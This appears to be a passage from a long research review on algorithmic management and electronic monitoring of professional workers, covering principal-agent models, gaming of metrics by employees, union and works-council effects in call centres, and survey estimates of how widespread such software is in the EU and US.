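Holmström and Milgrom (1991) point out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that the fixed part of pay "serves only to allocate" the joint gain between employer and employee. The table starts from an equal split and shows three possible outcomes for the fixed part after measurement noise falls. Each side's gain is what it gets above what it would have if it walked away, and the employee's gain is net of her costs of effort and risk.

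| | Share s | Fixed part F | Average pay | Employee's gain | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Noise of 1, fixed part unchanged | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Noise of 1, fixed part halved | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Noise of 1, no fixed part | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the fixed part of the employee's pay stays the same, she and the employer gain equally from the software. If it halves, the employer gets the whole gain. If there is no fixed part, her average pay is a third higher than at the start, but the increase does not make up for the extra effort and risk, so she is worse off and only just willing to stay. All three outcomes would appear as raises in a study of wages alone.

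The employee's share of the joint gain is 50% in the second row, 25% in the third and nothing in the last. These shares are the values of β in the bargaining formula, so her share depends on the bargaining power she already had. In Holmström's 1979 model, the least the employee will accept is a given, set by the market or by negotiation.

In some models, better measurement lowers an employee's pay. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) describes an employer that pays people a bonus when their findings match a colleague's. Someone who does no work still matches half the time by chance. If honest work produced a match three times out of four, the employer would have to pay, on average, three times the cost of the effort to make working worthwhile. If honest work always produced a match, twice the cost would be enough, and the employee's gain after effort would be half as large.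 The employer has a reason not to push matching that far, because people who all work on the same task discover nothing new.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that the gains from more precise measurement can fall towards zero as the incentive problem becomes less serious. The gains may be very small for a lawyer who would work hard anyway to protect her reputation.

### Trust in remote work

Managers who cannot measure results often control how people spend their time. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer restricts private activities during working hours most tightly when the main work is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can run errands at midday because any lost sales reduce her own pay, while an official on a fixed salary has less freedom. Holmström and Milgrom predicted that people who work from home would have more of their pay tied to performance, so the extra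 freedom may also bring less predictable pay.

This supports the claim that good measurement lets employers trust people to work from home, but it matters what the employer measures. Slides for Holmström's lecture, on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, pair close monitoring of output with few constraints on staff, and close monitoring of input with many. A firm that can judge an analyst by her forecasts has little reason to care when she writes them. Software that counts her keystrokes measures input, and she may respond by looking busy. *What Capital After Labor?* (2026) predicts that employees evaluated by time will put too much effort into being visibly present and too little into skills their employer cannot see.

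AI tools may make output a poorer guide to effort. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models research assistants who can use AI to produce a polished literature review with little thought of their own. Their supervisors then have a reason to set tasks that reveal how an assistant works. For the same reason, firms could monitor remote employees more closely. A firm might avoid this by paying for the finished work, whether the employee or the AI produced it. In the model in *What Capital After Labor?*, such a firm can also learn over time which employees improve on the AI's output.

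### Work that the score leaves out

Holmström and Milgrom's main objection to performance pay is that, in jobs with several tasks, paying for what an employer can measure draws effort away from what it cannot. This is known as the multitasking problem. They give the example of teachers paid according to pupils' test scores, who would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

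Suppose each extra unit of work an engineer puts into closing support tickets is worth 1 to her firm but takes away half a unit of mentoring. If a unit of mentoring is also worth 1, the net value of the extra ticket work is only 0.5, and the bonus should reflect that. If mentoring is worth 2, the net value is zero, and so is the best bonus, however accurately the software counts tickets. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so she would still work on a fixed salary. They also assume that people with nothing to gain from favouring one task will divide their time as the employer asks. If ticket work made mentoring easier, a larger bonus for tickets would make sense.

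Holmström's lecture includes two cases where people cheated to improve their measured results, rather than only neglecting other work. The American bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers daily on how many products they sold to customers. Some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge, which earned the bank about $2.6 million but led to $185 million in penalties and far greater damage to its reputation. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools, where 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Ranking software engineers by how much they use AI encourages similar gaming.

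One reply is to collect richer data. If software can assess the advice an engineer gives colleagues, her employer can reward that as well as ticket work. But where the two tasks compete fully for her time, she will favour whichever pays more, so the employer has to reward both equally. If it measures one poorly, it has to weaken the reward for both. Accurate ticket counts therefore help little until the employer can measure advice better too.

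The other reply is to use weaker incentives, which Holmström thinks is often the best policy inside firms. This limits the distortion, but it also weakens the claim that measurement rewards people for their real contribution, since a good score then brings little extra pay. Some pressure also remains without a bonus. Holmström notes that employees want to impress their superiors, and that performance indicators can strongly affect behaviour because they show what management wants. Employees may still spend less time mentoring because of a dashboard that managers describe as "for information only".

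An employer could instead split the work, giving one person the tickets and strong performance pay, and another the mentoring and a fixed salary. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer does best by dividing work this way and requiring more effort from the person whose work is easier to measure. For some professionals, that might turn the routine part of a varied job into a separate, closely scored job.

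### Taking the record to another employer

A record of good work could also raise an employee's pay by making it easier for her to leave, as it did in the bargaining example. This works only if she can obtain the record and other employers believe it.

Employers generally control the systems that hold performance data, and the records may include clients' confidential information. Data protection law gives people rights over data about themselves but not ownership of it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employee can ask for a copy of her personal data. Her right to move data to another organisation is narrower, covering only data that she provided and that the employer processes on the basis of her consent or a contract with her. A score that the employer calculated probably falls outside this right. The European Parliament has asked for rules that would require employers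 to give workers written information about algorithmic management systems on their first day, before major changes and on request. This information might help her understand her score, but a rival employer would need evidence of her results.

Even a full copy of an employee's performance record might not persuade a rival firm that she is good at her job. A score of 4.2 on one firm's dashboard means little to a firm with different tasks and benchmarks, and she could have altered the document. Her employer could confirm the record but has little reason to help her get a better offer. Some firms might still promise verified records to attract recruits, much as firms pay for qualifications that staff can later use elsewhere.

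Not every employee would benefit from being able to show rival employers a verified record. Suppose three analysts are worth 80, 100 and 120 to a rival that cannot tell them apart and offers each of them 100. Once they can show verified records, the best analyst does so and gets an offer of 120. The rival now values the other two at 90 on average, so the middle analyst shows her record as well, and the rival can infer that the third is worth 80. With β at 0.5, the best analyst's pay at her present firm rises by 10 and the weakest one's falls by 10. The middle analyst's pay stays the same, but she now has to show her record to keep it, and the three together are paid no more than before.

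Employees as a group could still gain if rival employers now make low offers because they suspect that anyone looking for a job has done badly in the last one. To test this, a firm could give verified performance records to a random half of its analysts, including those with low scores, and compare the two groups' outside offers, pay and departures over several years.

Many professionals already have evidence that other employers can check, such as a lawyer's reported cases or an engineer's public code, so a dashboard would add little. A verified record would be worth more to a hospital nurse or an analyst who writes only for internal use, though details of patients or clients might have to be removed first.

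## The case that skills and institutions decide the outcome

The two earlier arguments start from what the software can monitor, while a third group of researchers starts from the workplace that adopts it. They think the same program can weaken employees in one office and do them little harm, or some good, in another, depending on how scarce the employees' skills are, what their profession expects of them, and what unions and the law allow the employer to do with the data.

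*Algorithmic management in a work context* (Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, 2021) describes algorithmic management as a joint product of technology and organisational choice. People have to choose an algorithm's objective, the tasks it takes over, and whether anyone must act on its recommendations. One firm may apply a suggested rating automatically, while another using the same product lets a manager disregard it.

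Jarrahi and colleagues see a pattern in these choices. They observe that employers introduce such systems fastest where the systems add to managers' power, and that senior managers are keener on them than middle managers. Management as a whole gains control, but individual managers may lose some because they get less practice making decisions and their firm may be unable to adjust software it rents.

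The evidence that results vary comes mostly from case studies. Rani and Williams, in *From Taylorism to Algorithmic Management*, draw on cases from six sectors and seven countries and report "widely varying outcomes for seemingly similar technologies". Riso and colleagues describe a comparison by the EU's workplace safety agency of two car companies that used software to allocate tasks and monitor performance. At the Belgian company, managers imposed an opaque system and used it to enforce productivity, and staff worked intensely with little autonomy. At the Italian one, workers helped to shape the tools and gained autonomy and skills. But the Belgian company also had high turnover and many temporary staff, so the companies differed in more than how they introduced the software.

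### Ignoring a score, or reading it differently

Angèle Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compares web newsrooms, where software counts readers' clicks, with criminal courts, where software estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again. Journalists and legal professionals alike dragged their feet, gamed the tools or openly criticised them, creating a gap between the tools' intended and actual effects that Christin calls "decoupling".

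Later research on American courts also found decoupling. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), some court staff use risk scores in pretrial hearings more than others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania have overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool introduced in 2020. Schwarting and Ulbricht (2022) connect this kind of behaviour with judges' legally guaranteed freedom to decide and their ability to play down a score and keep it out of their legal reasoning.

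Few employees have a judge's job security, and the scores judges see describe other people. An analyst can hardly ignore a score of her own work if her manager reads it before deciding on her raise.

Journalists are closer to the analyst's position, because click counts measure how their own articles perform. Christin observed a news website in New York and another in Paris. According to a summary of her findings on the sociology website The Society Pages, the New York editors relied heavily on traffic figures and often used them to set goals, but their staff writers paid less attention to them. The Paris editors gave the figures less weight, and some thought that relying on them too much harmed journalistic integrity. Yet their writers watched the figures closely, and some said the figures affected their mood or their reporting decisions. Christin attributes the contrast to differences in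 the history and norms of journalism in the two countries. Metrics may therefore influence the people whose work they measure even when managers give them little weight.

Professionals can also reinterpret metrics. *Making Peace with Metrics* (Christin and Petre, 2020) draws on 177 interviews and long-term observation at newsrooms and a company that sells audience-tracking software. Some journalists separated good metrics from bad ones or adopted measures built for their own newsroom. Others treated traffic as democratic feedback, or as a way to pay for more serious work. These approaches stopped working when managers tied the metrics too openly to revenue. Morale then fell, and in extreme cases the organisation collapsed.

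It is doubtful how much of this counts as power. Christin and Petre note that journalists' objections grew quieter over the 2010s as metrics became routine. They also cite Petre's earlier finding that analytics companies deliberately make their tools ambiguous, so that journalists can find their own meaning in the figures and will trust and comply with them. A journalist who has come to accept click counts in this way may pursue them more willingly than one who still complains.

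A professional code or licence strengthens a worker's position when she refuses an instruction. American rules of professional conduct forbid lawyers to let whoever pays for a client's case direct their professional judgement. A nurse may have to answer to her licensing body for following a bad instruction, so her employer cannot easily dismiss her refusal as stubbornness. Licensing also makes a worker harder to replace, since an unlicensed colleague cannot legally take over the work, however good the records of it are. Most software engineers and analysts have no such protection.

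Managers can also protect judgement by using a score loosely. Jarrahi and colleagues describe managers who resisted forecasting software, but also people under time pressure who accept whatever a system suggests. Riso and colleagues cite a survey of 329 employees at a Chinese IT services firm, in which algorithmic management did more harm to employees' ability to improvise when they relied heavily on the systems in their daily tasks. Brayne and Christin, who compared police and courts, conclude that predictive software moves discretion to less visible parts of an organisation instead of removing it. An employee may benefit when her manager quietly overrules a poor score, but she has no right to this, and the next manager may decide otherwise.

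### Four call centres with similar software

Virginia Doellgast, a professor of employment relations at Cornell, has tried to separate the effect of institutions from that of technology by comparing similar workplaces in different countries. *Institutions as constraints and resources* (Doellgast and Marsden, 2018) compares call centres at four former state telephone companies between 2010 and 2012: BT in Britain, TDC in Denmark, France Télécom and Deutsche Telekom. The call centres all served household customers, set similar goals and used similar technology to monitor staff. New recruits had four to six weeks' training, and core staff had typically stayed for 15 to 20 years.

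The companies differed in how hard it was to dismiss people and in how much say employee representatives had over the way managers measured and rewarded work.

| | Protection from dismissal | Employees' say | After a poor score | Pay linked to performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | Moderate | Moderate | Coaching, then discipline and possible dismissal | Bonuses in sales; raises depended on a yearly grade |
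| TDC | Moderate | Strong | Coaching, with a real threat of dismissal | Extra 7–10% for all staff, partly by team |
| France Télécom | Strong | Moderate | Coaching, with no clear penalty | Bonuses in sales; managers chose who else got a raise |
| Deutsche Telekom | Strong | Strong | Coaching; dismissal rare | 20% of pay for most staff; teams could contest their goals |

BT agents who missed their targets for three weeks went on a coaching plan and faced a formal case if they did not improve. Almost every agent at the centre the researchers visited had been on a plan at least once. From about 2008, the unions accused BT of marking down competent people to get them to leave. In 2010 the company agreed to state its expectations clearly, but a union official said that after six months it went back to grading on a curve, which guarantees some low grades.

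France Télécom also recorded calls and measured individuals in many ways. But about 70% of its staff were civil servants with very strong job protection, and French law made it hard to dismiss the others. Its managers therefore focused on personal training plans. Agents' pay still depended heavily on their managers' opinion, and one union representative complained that no two people doing the same work earned the same.

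Deutsche Telekom needed the agreement of its works council, a body elected by employees, on some matters, including monitoring. The two sides agreed to limit how often managers could monitor staff and what they could do with the data. The company began recording calls only in the late 2000s. Team leaders reviewed an anonymised sample three times a week, although they could recognise the voices. If two-thirds of a team objected to its goals, a joint committee reviewed the goals. In one region with 300 to 350 teams, the committee received 52 appeals in a single quarter. Specialised sales staff had 30% of their pay at risk, and some met only 30–50% of their goals. After several days of strikes in 2012, a new agreement reduced the share at risk to 20%.

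About 90% of BT's staff belonged to a union, compared with roughly 20% at France Télécom, but a poor score put employees at greater risk at BT. Union membership evidently mattered less here than employees' rights. At TDC, a strong say in the system made it seem fairer and reduced conflict, but managers could still dismiss people who missed their targets.

Doellgast and Marsden acknowledge that four companies with a public-sector past are a narrow sample. They interviewed 109 managers, supervisors and employee representatives but did not survey the agents themselves, so their evidence is stronger on how the companies used the data than on how much agents gained. Because skills were similar at all four companies, the comparison tests the effect of institutions but not the effect of scarce skill.

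Doellgast's *Collective voice under decentralized bargaining* matched two German call-centre cases with two American ones and found that the German workers had broad skills and discretion, while the American workers faced tight discipline. *Worker Voice and Mutual Gains From Remote Performance Management* (O'Brady, Doellgast and Starcevic, 2025) found that a strong collective voice limited electronic monitoring and discipline of remote staff in Canadian, American and German call centres. In a survey of Nordic union members that Riso and colleagues cite, employees' influence protected their autonomy but did not remove the extra stress associated with algorithmic management.

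A works council can also act before an employer buys a tool. *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* (Greco, 2023) reports that management at one German telecoms company agreed to consult the council before buying new technology and to set out its plans for digital tools two years ahead. Comparisons of installed software may understate this influence because they leave out tools that a council persuaded the employer not to buy.

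### If AI makes the skill less scarce

Rights that employees won when they were hard to replace may be difficult to defend once AI lets a junior colleague, or someone in another country, do the same work. Tech Newsday's *AI accent-masking in call centres sparks scrutiny in Canada* (2026) reports that Canadian unions say at least one big telecoms company has used AI to soften offshore agents' accents in real time, and fear this will speed up outsourcing. An agreement that limits monitoring does not help people whose jobs have gone abroad.

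Even Deutsche Telekom's works council allowed more monitoring over time in return for job security and restrictions on outsourcing, and Doellgast and Marsden conclude that its power to impose limits had declined. Doellgast, Nohara and Tchobanian (2009) found in *Institutional change and the restructuring of service work* that employee representatives in French and German telecoms kept strong influence in core workplaces, but that their focus on these workplaces contributed to falling bargaining coverage and growing wage inequality elsewhere.

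The bargaining formula shows why an agreement at a single firm may not fully protect pay. In the earlier example, the analyst's pay fell from 120 to 100 when her employer captured her know-how. Now suppose her works council prevents the capture, but rival firms use AI to manage with fewer analysts, and her best outside offer drops from 90 to 60. Her pay falls to 105. That is 20 more than the 85 she would get without the works council's agreement, but still less than 120. Restoring her pay to 120 would require the same limits to cover the rival firms, through a law or a sector-wide agreement.

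Defenders of the third view can reply that the call-centre agents never had scarce skills. At France Télécom and Deutsche Telekom, employment law, civil-service status and the works council's rights gave strong protection to people with only a few weeks' training. Better AI leaves these protections in place, although employers may push harder against them. AI may also make other skills scarce. Jarrahi and colleagues expect employees who can question and correct an algorithm's output to gain power, but warn that firms may train only a few people to do so. The reply works better for a German call-centre agent than for an American software engineer, who may have no union or works council and depends mostly on other firms wanting to hire her.

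### Where the three views part

Proponents of all three views accept that outcomes vary, but they disagree partly about what the data reveal. If the data mainly show effort or working methods, employers stand to gain. If they mainly show results, underrated employees stand to gain too. Doellgast and other comparative researchers would add that who gains also depends on what the employer has agreed not to record. To settle this, researchers need to know what the software in professional offices captures and whose pay changes afterwards.

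Whether professional judgement survives is also in dispute. Kellogg and colleagues expect recommendations and ratings to narrow it. Holmström and Milgrom's model gives a reason to expect it to widen where employers can measure results. Christin's research suggests that judgement survives where professionals can ignore a score without being punished. It would help to know what happens to a nurse or an engineer who goes against the software's recommendation, and whether doing so becomes harder as the software gets more accurate.

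The remaining disagreement is over whether employees can act together. Rogers fears that monitoring stops them from organising. The case for better measurement depends less on organising, since an employee with a good record can bargain alone. Doellgast's comparisons suggest that collective rights largely determine what an employer may do with a score. Testing this would require comparing organised and unorganised staff who work under the same tool, and counting the groups that monitoring had deterred from organising.

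## How far it has reached salaried professionals

Surveys of algorithmic management give very different figures. In the OECD's survey of managers, 90% of American firms had at least one tool from a long list. In AIM-WORK, the survey of EU workers by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, about 2% of workers faced every main kind of digital monitoring and algorithmic management at once. The figures may both be accurate, since they measure different things, but neither shows how many engineers, lawyers or analysts have an employer that uses software to watch or score their work, which is the number that matters for their bargaining power.

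### Why the estimates run from 90% to 2%

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary widely between surveys. De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament's research service, compared four surveys from 2024. In the OECD's survey, 78% of German firms used algorithmic management, but in a survey of establishments by the EU's workplace safety agency, 16.5% did. Two surveys of workers put the figure for Germany at 38.1% and 47.5%. The surveys also rank countries differently. In the European Working Conditions Survey, Denmark had the highest share of affected workers in the EU, at 70.1%. In a Eurobarometer poll, 47% of Danish workers reported algorithmic management at their workplace, below the EU average. De Micheli and colleagues concluded that these surveys cannot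 provide a clear benchmark.

Much of the gap comes from the definition. The OECD counts a firm as a user if it has any one of fifteen tools, so a firm that logs working hours counts the same as one that ranks its staff and penalises those at the bottom. The OECD acknowledges in a note that its high rates are due to this breadth. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues object that such a definition lumps harmless practices together with intrusive ones, which makes it hard to compare countries or study the effects on workers. The wording of the questions also matters. The Working Conditions Survey asks whether "a computer programme" monitors the worker's performance, while the OECD asks managers about software that partially or fully automates monitoring, which could cover much more.

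The share of firms that use the software also differs from the share of workers it affects. Suppose a town has 90 firms with 5 employees each and 10 firms with 200 each, and that nine of the small firms and six of the large ones use the software. Then 15% of firms use it, but those firms employ 1,245 of the town's 2,450 workers, or 51%. If each firm uses it on only a fifth of its staff, it affects about 10% of workers. Large firms do adopt these systems more often. In the safety agency's survey, 28% of large companies used them, compared with 13% of the smallest.

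Estimates differ even when they come from the same survey. De Micheli and colleagues calculated from the Working Conditions Survey that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) used the same survey but covered only employees and reported three uses separately. A program monitored the performance of 19% of employees, allocated tasks to 18% and set the working hours of 10%. At most 47% could therefore have reported at least one of these uses, and the share is likely lower because some employees probably reported more than one. De Micheli and colleagues therefore probably counted a wider set of uses.

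The Lithuanian research agency Visionary Analytics estimated for the European Commission that a quarter of workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made (Desmarais, *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, Euronews). The study came out in March 2025, but its analysis covers the period up to September 2023, according to *Study on challenges, opportunities and trends in algorithmic management*, a notice from the German occupational safety body KAN.

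| Source | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | 90% in the US, 79% in four European countries, 40% in Japan | Firms with at least one of 15 tools |
| Eurobarometer | 51.3% | EU workers who report it at their workplace |
| Working Conditions Survey, De Micheli and colleagues | 42.3% | EU workers whose work it affects |
| Commission study | About 25% | European workplaces that automate managers' decisions |
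| Working Conditions Survey, Eurofound | 19%, 18% and 10% | EU employees, for each of three uses |
| EU workplace safety agency | 14.5% | EU firms that use it |
| AIM-WORK | About 2% | EU workers who face all the main kinds at once |

The surveys disagree less when the question is narrow. According to De Micheli and colleagues, 44% of firms in the OECD's four European countries used software to track working time. In AIM-WORK, 37% of workers said their employer digitally recorded their hours. These figures are much closer than the headline numbers, although the surveys cover different countries and one counts firms and the other counts workers.

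### What managers report

The OECD's figures for each type of tool are more useful here than its overall rate. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, 69% of firms had tools that instruct workers and 67% had tools that monitor them, but only 35% had tools that evaluate them. The share of firms with evaluation tools ranged from 27% in Italy to 40% in France, and was 11% in Japan. American firms commonly had all three types, and more than three-quarters of American managers said their firm had at least ten of the fifteen tools.

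Across the six countries, firms were also more likely to have software tools for rewarding good performance (23%) than for sanctioning poor performance (14%). Reward tools may still disadvantage salaried staff, since an analyst can lose money by missing a bonus that her colleagues receive. Intrusive monitoring was also less common. In the four European countries, 15% of firms used software to track how fast people worked and 6% used it to analyse the content or tone of conversations and emails.

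Of the managers whose firms used the tools, 60% thought the software had improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information and autonomy and letting them decide faster. They were judging their own decisions, so the figure is stronger evidence of their satisfaction than of the quality of their decisions. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase.

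Nearly two-thirds of these managers had at least one concern about the software. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable when it contributed to a wrong decision. Twenty-seven percent said they could not follow its logic, and the same share thought it did not protect workers' health properly.

Managers at firms without algorithmic management gave reasons for not using it that suggest employees already have some influence. High cost was the most common reason in every country studied. Staff resistance came second in the European countries and Japan, where De Micheli and colleagues report that between 56% and 67% of these managers mentioned it. In the United States, the second most common reason was a lack of skills. Some managers may blame staff resistance when the firm itself had little interest in the tools.

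The OECD's survey of managers measures use by firms, so it cannot show how much of the software reaches professional staff. A bank that reports having a leaderboard, for example, may use it only in its call centre. The American rate of 90% has the same limitation.

### What workers report

AIM-WORK comes closer because it asked workers about their own jobs. Between October 2024 and January 2025, interviewers reached 70,316 people of working age by calling a random sample of mobile numbers in all 27 EU countries. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population by age, gender, region and employment status.

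Recording time was by far the most common form of monitoring. Employers recorded the hours of 37% and logged the arrivals, departures or movements of 36%, usually through a swipe card. They tracked the internet use of 14%, the calls or emails of 12%, and the keystrokes, screens or documents of 11%. These less common kinds matter more for professionals, because an employer can learn little about how a lawyer drafts a contract from a record of her hours but might learn a lot from a record of her documents.

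The questions on algorithmic management asked whether automatic systems sometimes did a manager's work with little or no human input. Software set schedules for 24% of workers, allocated tasks to 21%, gave points, prizes or similar rewards to 13%, ranked 12% against their colleagues and set the pace of work for 5%. The questions did not cover programs that only suggest a rating to a manager, which is probably how a good deal of professional appraisal works.

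Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues sorted the practices into four groups, which are physical monitoring, activity monitoring, algorithmic direction and algorithmic evaluation. Physical monitoring follows where people are, for example through cameras or vehicle trackers, and activity monitoring records what they do on computers and phones. About 2% of workers, or three to four million people, faced at least one practice from every group.

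The more relevant category for professionals is what Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues call informational platformisation, a combination of activity monitoring and algorithmic evaluation typical of office work. It covered 9% of workers and was most common in finance and insurance, followed by professional services. Fewer than half of these workers faced only those two practices, and software also directed most of the others.

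These answers depend on what workers know. About half of those who reported monitoring said their employer had explicitly told them about it. The rest had found out some other way, and monitored workers who never found out would have answered no. The share of all monitored workers whose employer told them is therefore probably lower than half. Employers informed workers more often in some countries with a lot of monitoring, such as Czechia and Poland, where more than 60% had been informed, than in Austria or the Netherlands, where monitoring was less common.

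Trade union research also found uncertainty among workers. In a survey of 1,395 workers reported in *Algorithmic Management* (Holubová, 2022), a third knew of algorithmic management tools at their workplace, a third believed there were none, and the rest did not know. Most respondents worked in information technology and telecoms, according to *Algorithmic management*, an article from the union federation UNI Europa. They might recognise such software more easily than most people, so the share who could not tell may be higher elsewhere.

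### Professionals, clerks and machine operators

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also used AIM-WORK to compare the practices that workers in different occupations face. They combined related answers into scores, with the average worker at 0, and counted how many of eight forms of algorithmic management each person reported.

| Occupation | Activity monitoring | Algorithmic direction | Algorithmic evaluation | Forms of algorithmic management |
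|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.91 |
| Managers | 0.11 | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Technicians | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Clerks | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Machine operators | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.19 |
| Average worker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

Employers monitor professionals' computers and communications more than the average worker's, though less than clerks'. But software directs and scores professionals slightly less than it does the average worker, and clearly less than it does clerks and machine operators. The differences are modest, and professionals report almost as many forms of algorithmic management as the average worker.

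The Working Conditions Survey shows a similar ranking. De Micheli and colleagues found that algorithmic management affected 55% of clerks, 49% of technicians, 47% of managers and 45% of professionals, compared with 42% of all workers. Eurofound also found it more common among clerks, technicians and machine operators than among professionals and managers. The two analyses define algorithmic management differently, yet both place professionals below clerks and technicians, which makes that ranking somewhat more credible.

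One would expect this pattern if professional work is hard to put into numbers. A professional's computer can record her work anyway, so employers may start capturing her know-how long before any program can score her, while she would still tell an interviewer that no algorithm manages her. Few professionals can yet get the fairer scores that employers' organisations promise.

Schoolteachers and software engineers are both professionals, but their employers monitor them differently. De Micheli and colleagues found that algorithmic management affected 69% of workers in financial services but 34% in education. The share in health was close to the average, although AIM-WORK found that the software used there does more to direct staff than to evaluate them.

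Among 683 people in AIM-WORK who worked in banking, 31% said their employer monitored their calls or emails, and 21% said it monitored their computer use. Among 180 policy administration professionals, the figures were 30% and 19%. Both groups were more than twice as likely as the average worker to have their calls or emails monitored. Eurofound notes that regulation may drive algorithmic management in finance, so a bank may be recording calls because it has to, though it still has the recordings.

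Activity monitoring was somewhat more common among people who worked from home, which casts some doubt on the hope that better measurement would let employers leave remote staff alone. Employers may trust remote workers less, or office work may simply be easier both to do at home and to record.

### Differences between countries

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues compared workers with similar jobs, ages and employers and found the largest differences in algorithmic management between countries. They also found a large difference for people who used only mobile devices at work. Poland and Spain had the highest levels and Greece the lowest. Employers monitored the computer use of 16% of workers in France and 8% in Germany.

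Germany is the more interesting case for the third view. Relatively few German workers face the combination of cameras, trackers and automatic instructions, although the country has a great deal of manufacturing, where these are common. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that works councils may explain this, citing case studies in which councils limited what employers could do. Their explanation fits Doellgast's comparison of call centres, but the survey did not test it. Low levels can also have less encouraging causes. In Greece, for example, many people use few digital tools at work.

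Algorithmic management appears to be more common where workers have representatives. De Micheli and colleagues found that it affected 47% of workers in workplaces with a union or safety representative and 32% elsewhere. They think this is because workplaces with representatives tend to be larger and more formal. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues still found a small positive link with union presence after allowing for firm size and other differences. Representatives may make workers more aware of the software, or workers may organise where there is more of it. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

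### Skilled freelancers on online platforms

Professionals who find freelance work through websites face much closer control. Eurofound and the European Labour Authority surveyed almost 4,000 online platform workers, including software developers, technology consultants and online teachers, in 15 EU countries. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports that platforms tracked time for 78% of them, communications for 67%, and screens or keystrokes for 53%. Leaderboards and points were nearly as common.

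Eurofound grouped these practices into four regimes. The strictest, which covered 43% of respondents, combined heavy surveillance, rankings, little choice of tasks and penalties for poor performance. It applied to more than half of the software developers and 51% of the technology consultants. Only 10% of developers worked under the loosest regime, which resembles ordinary freelancing.

Online platforms use algorithms to manage even complex professional work. Eurofound suggests they can do this because they break the work into specific tasks, which software can then assign and check. It regards these platforms as a test case for ordinary employment. An employer could similarly split a developer's job into small tickets.

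The figures are weak evidence of how common such control is among salaried developers, though. Platforms deal with strangers, often in other countries, and may monitor them because there is no supervisor or long working relationship to rely on. Freelancers also differ in how much monitoring they have to accept. Platforms monitored the screens of 38% of workers aged 50 to 65, compared with 57% of those under 35. Eurofound thinks older workers may use their experience and reputation to find less intensively managed work. This fits the idea that a good outside option protects people from surveillance.

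### Whether it is spreading

Most of these surveys took place only once, or their questions changed, so they cannot show how quickly algorithmic management is reaching professionals. The closest thing to a trend is the comparison between AIM-WORK and its pilot, which the same research centre ran in Germany and Spain in 2022. In the pilot, software set the shifts or working time of just over 10% of German workers and almost 20% of Spanish workers. In AIM-WORK, the figures were 23% and 32%.

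Part of this large increase over about two years is probably due to changes in the survey method. The pilot used face-to-face interviews, while AIM-WORK used telephone interviews and a shorter, reworded questionnaire. The share of workers who said they used no digital tools fell from about a third to 8% between the two surveys, and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues attribute most of that fall to a change in the question. They don't estimate how much the survey changes contributed to the increase in automatic scheduling.

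Visionary Analytics expects the use of algorithmic management to grow rapidly over the next ten years, and De Micheli and colleagues estimate that the share of EU workers affected could rise from 42.3% to 55.5% in the medium term. Both projections have uncertain starting points. The fieldwork for AIM-WORK ended in January 2025, and Eurofound's 2026 report on employees uses data from 2024, so neither covers what employers have installed since.

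Repeating AIM-WORK with the same questions and telephone method would show how the results change over time. The new survey would need enough interviews to report results for engineers, lawyers and teachers separately. It should also ask whether the records employers keep affect raises or train AI systems, since the existing questions mostly cover what employers collect. Researchers could ask a sample of employers to list the software they use and then survey their professional staff. Comparing the answers would show how much monitoring employees do not know about, which a survey of workers alone cannot measure.

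## What monitoring does to effort, pay and working conditions in offices

A log of an analyst's keystrokes affects her pay only after a person or program turns it into a score, compares the score with her colleagues' and uses the result to decide on her raise. Each step can lose information about her work. Research on office monitoring deals mostly with effort and stress, and much less with raises.

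### From a login to a raise

Most monitoring data are by-products of ordinary office systems. The network logs when an employee signs in and out, and a program on her laptop can count keystrokes, note which application is open and mark her as idle if she touches nothing for a few minutes. The phone system records the length of her calls, and shared folders store each version of a file with the name of whoever changed it. Workforce software can combine such data with calendars to work out how much time people spend in meetings and which employees influence others, as Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) note in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*. Scientific American reports that the world market for employee monitoring should exceed $4 billion in 2026.

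Somebody then has to set the scoring rules, such as how many minutes without a keystroke count as idle and how much active time should matter compared with finished documents. The software usually compares the result with a team average and presents it to the manager as a dashboard, an alert or a suggested rating. The manager may use it to set a raise, issue a warning or draw up a list of people to dismiss.

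Take an invented analyst at an insurance company who works 40 hours one week, mainly on a forecast of claims.

| Work | Hours | Hours recorded as active |
|---|---|---|
| Building the forecast in a spreadsheet | 14 | 13 |
| Email and chat | 6 | 6 |
| Online meetings | 6 | 6 |
| Reading a regulator's report, mostly on paper | 5 | 1 |
| Helping a new colleague at his desk | 4 | 0 |
| Calling claims offices about an odd figure, on her own phone | 3 | 0 |
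| Going through her assumptions at a whiteboard | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 26 |

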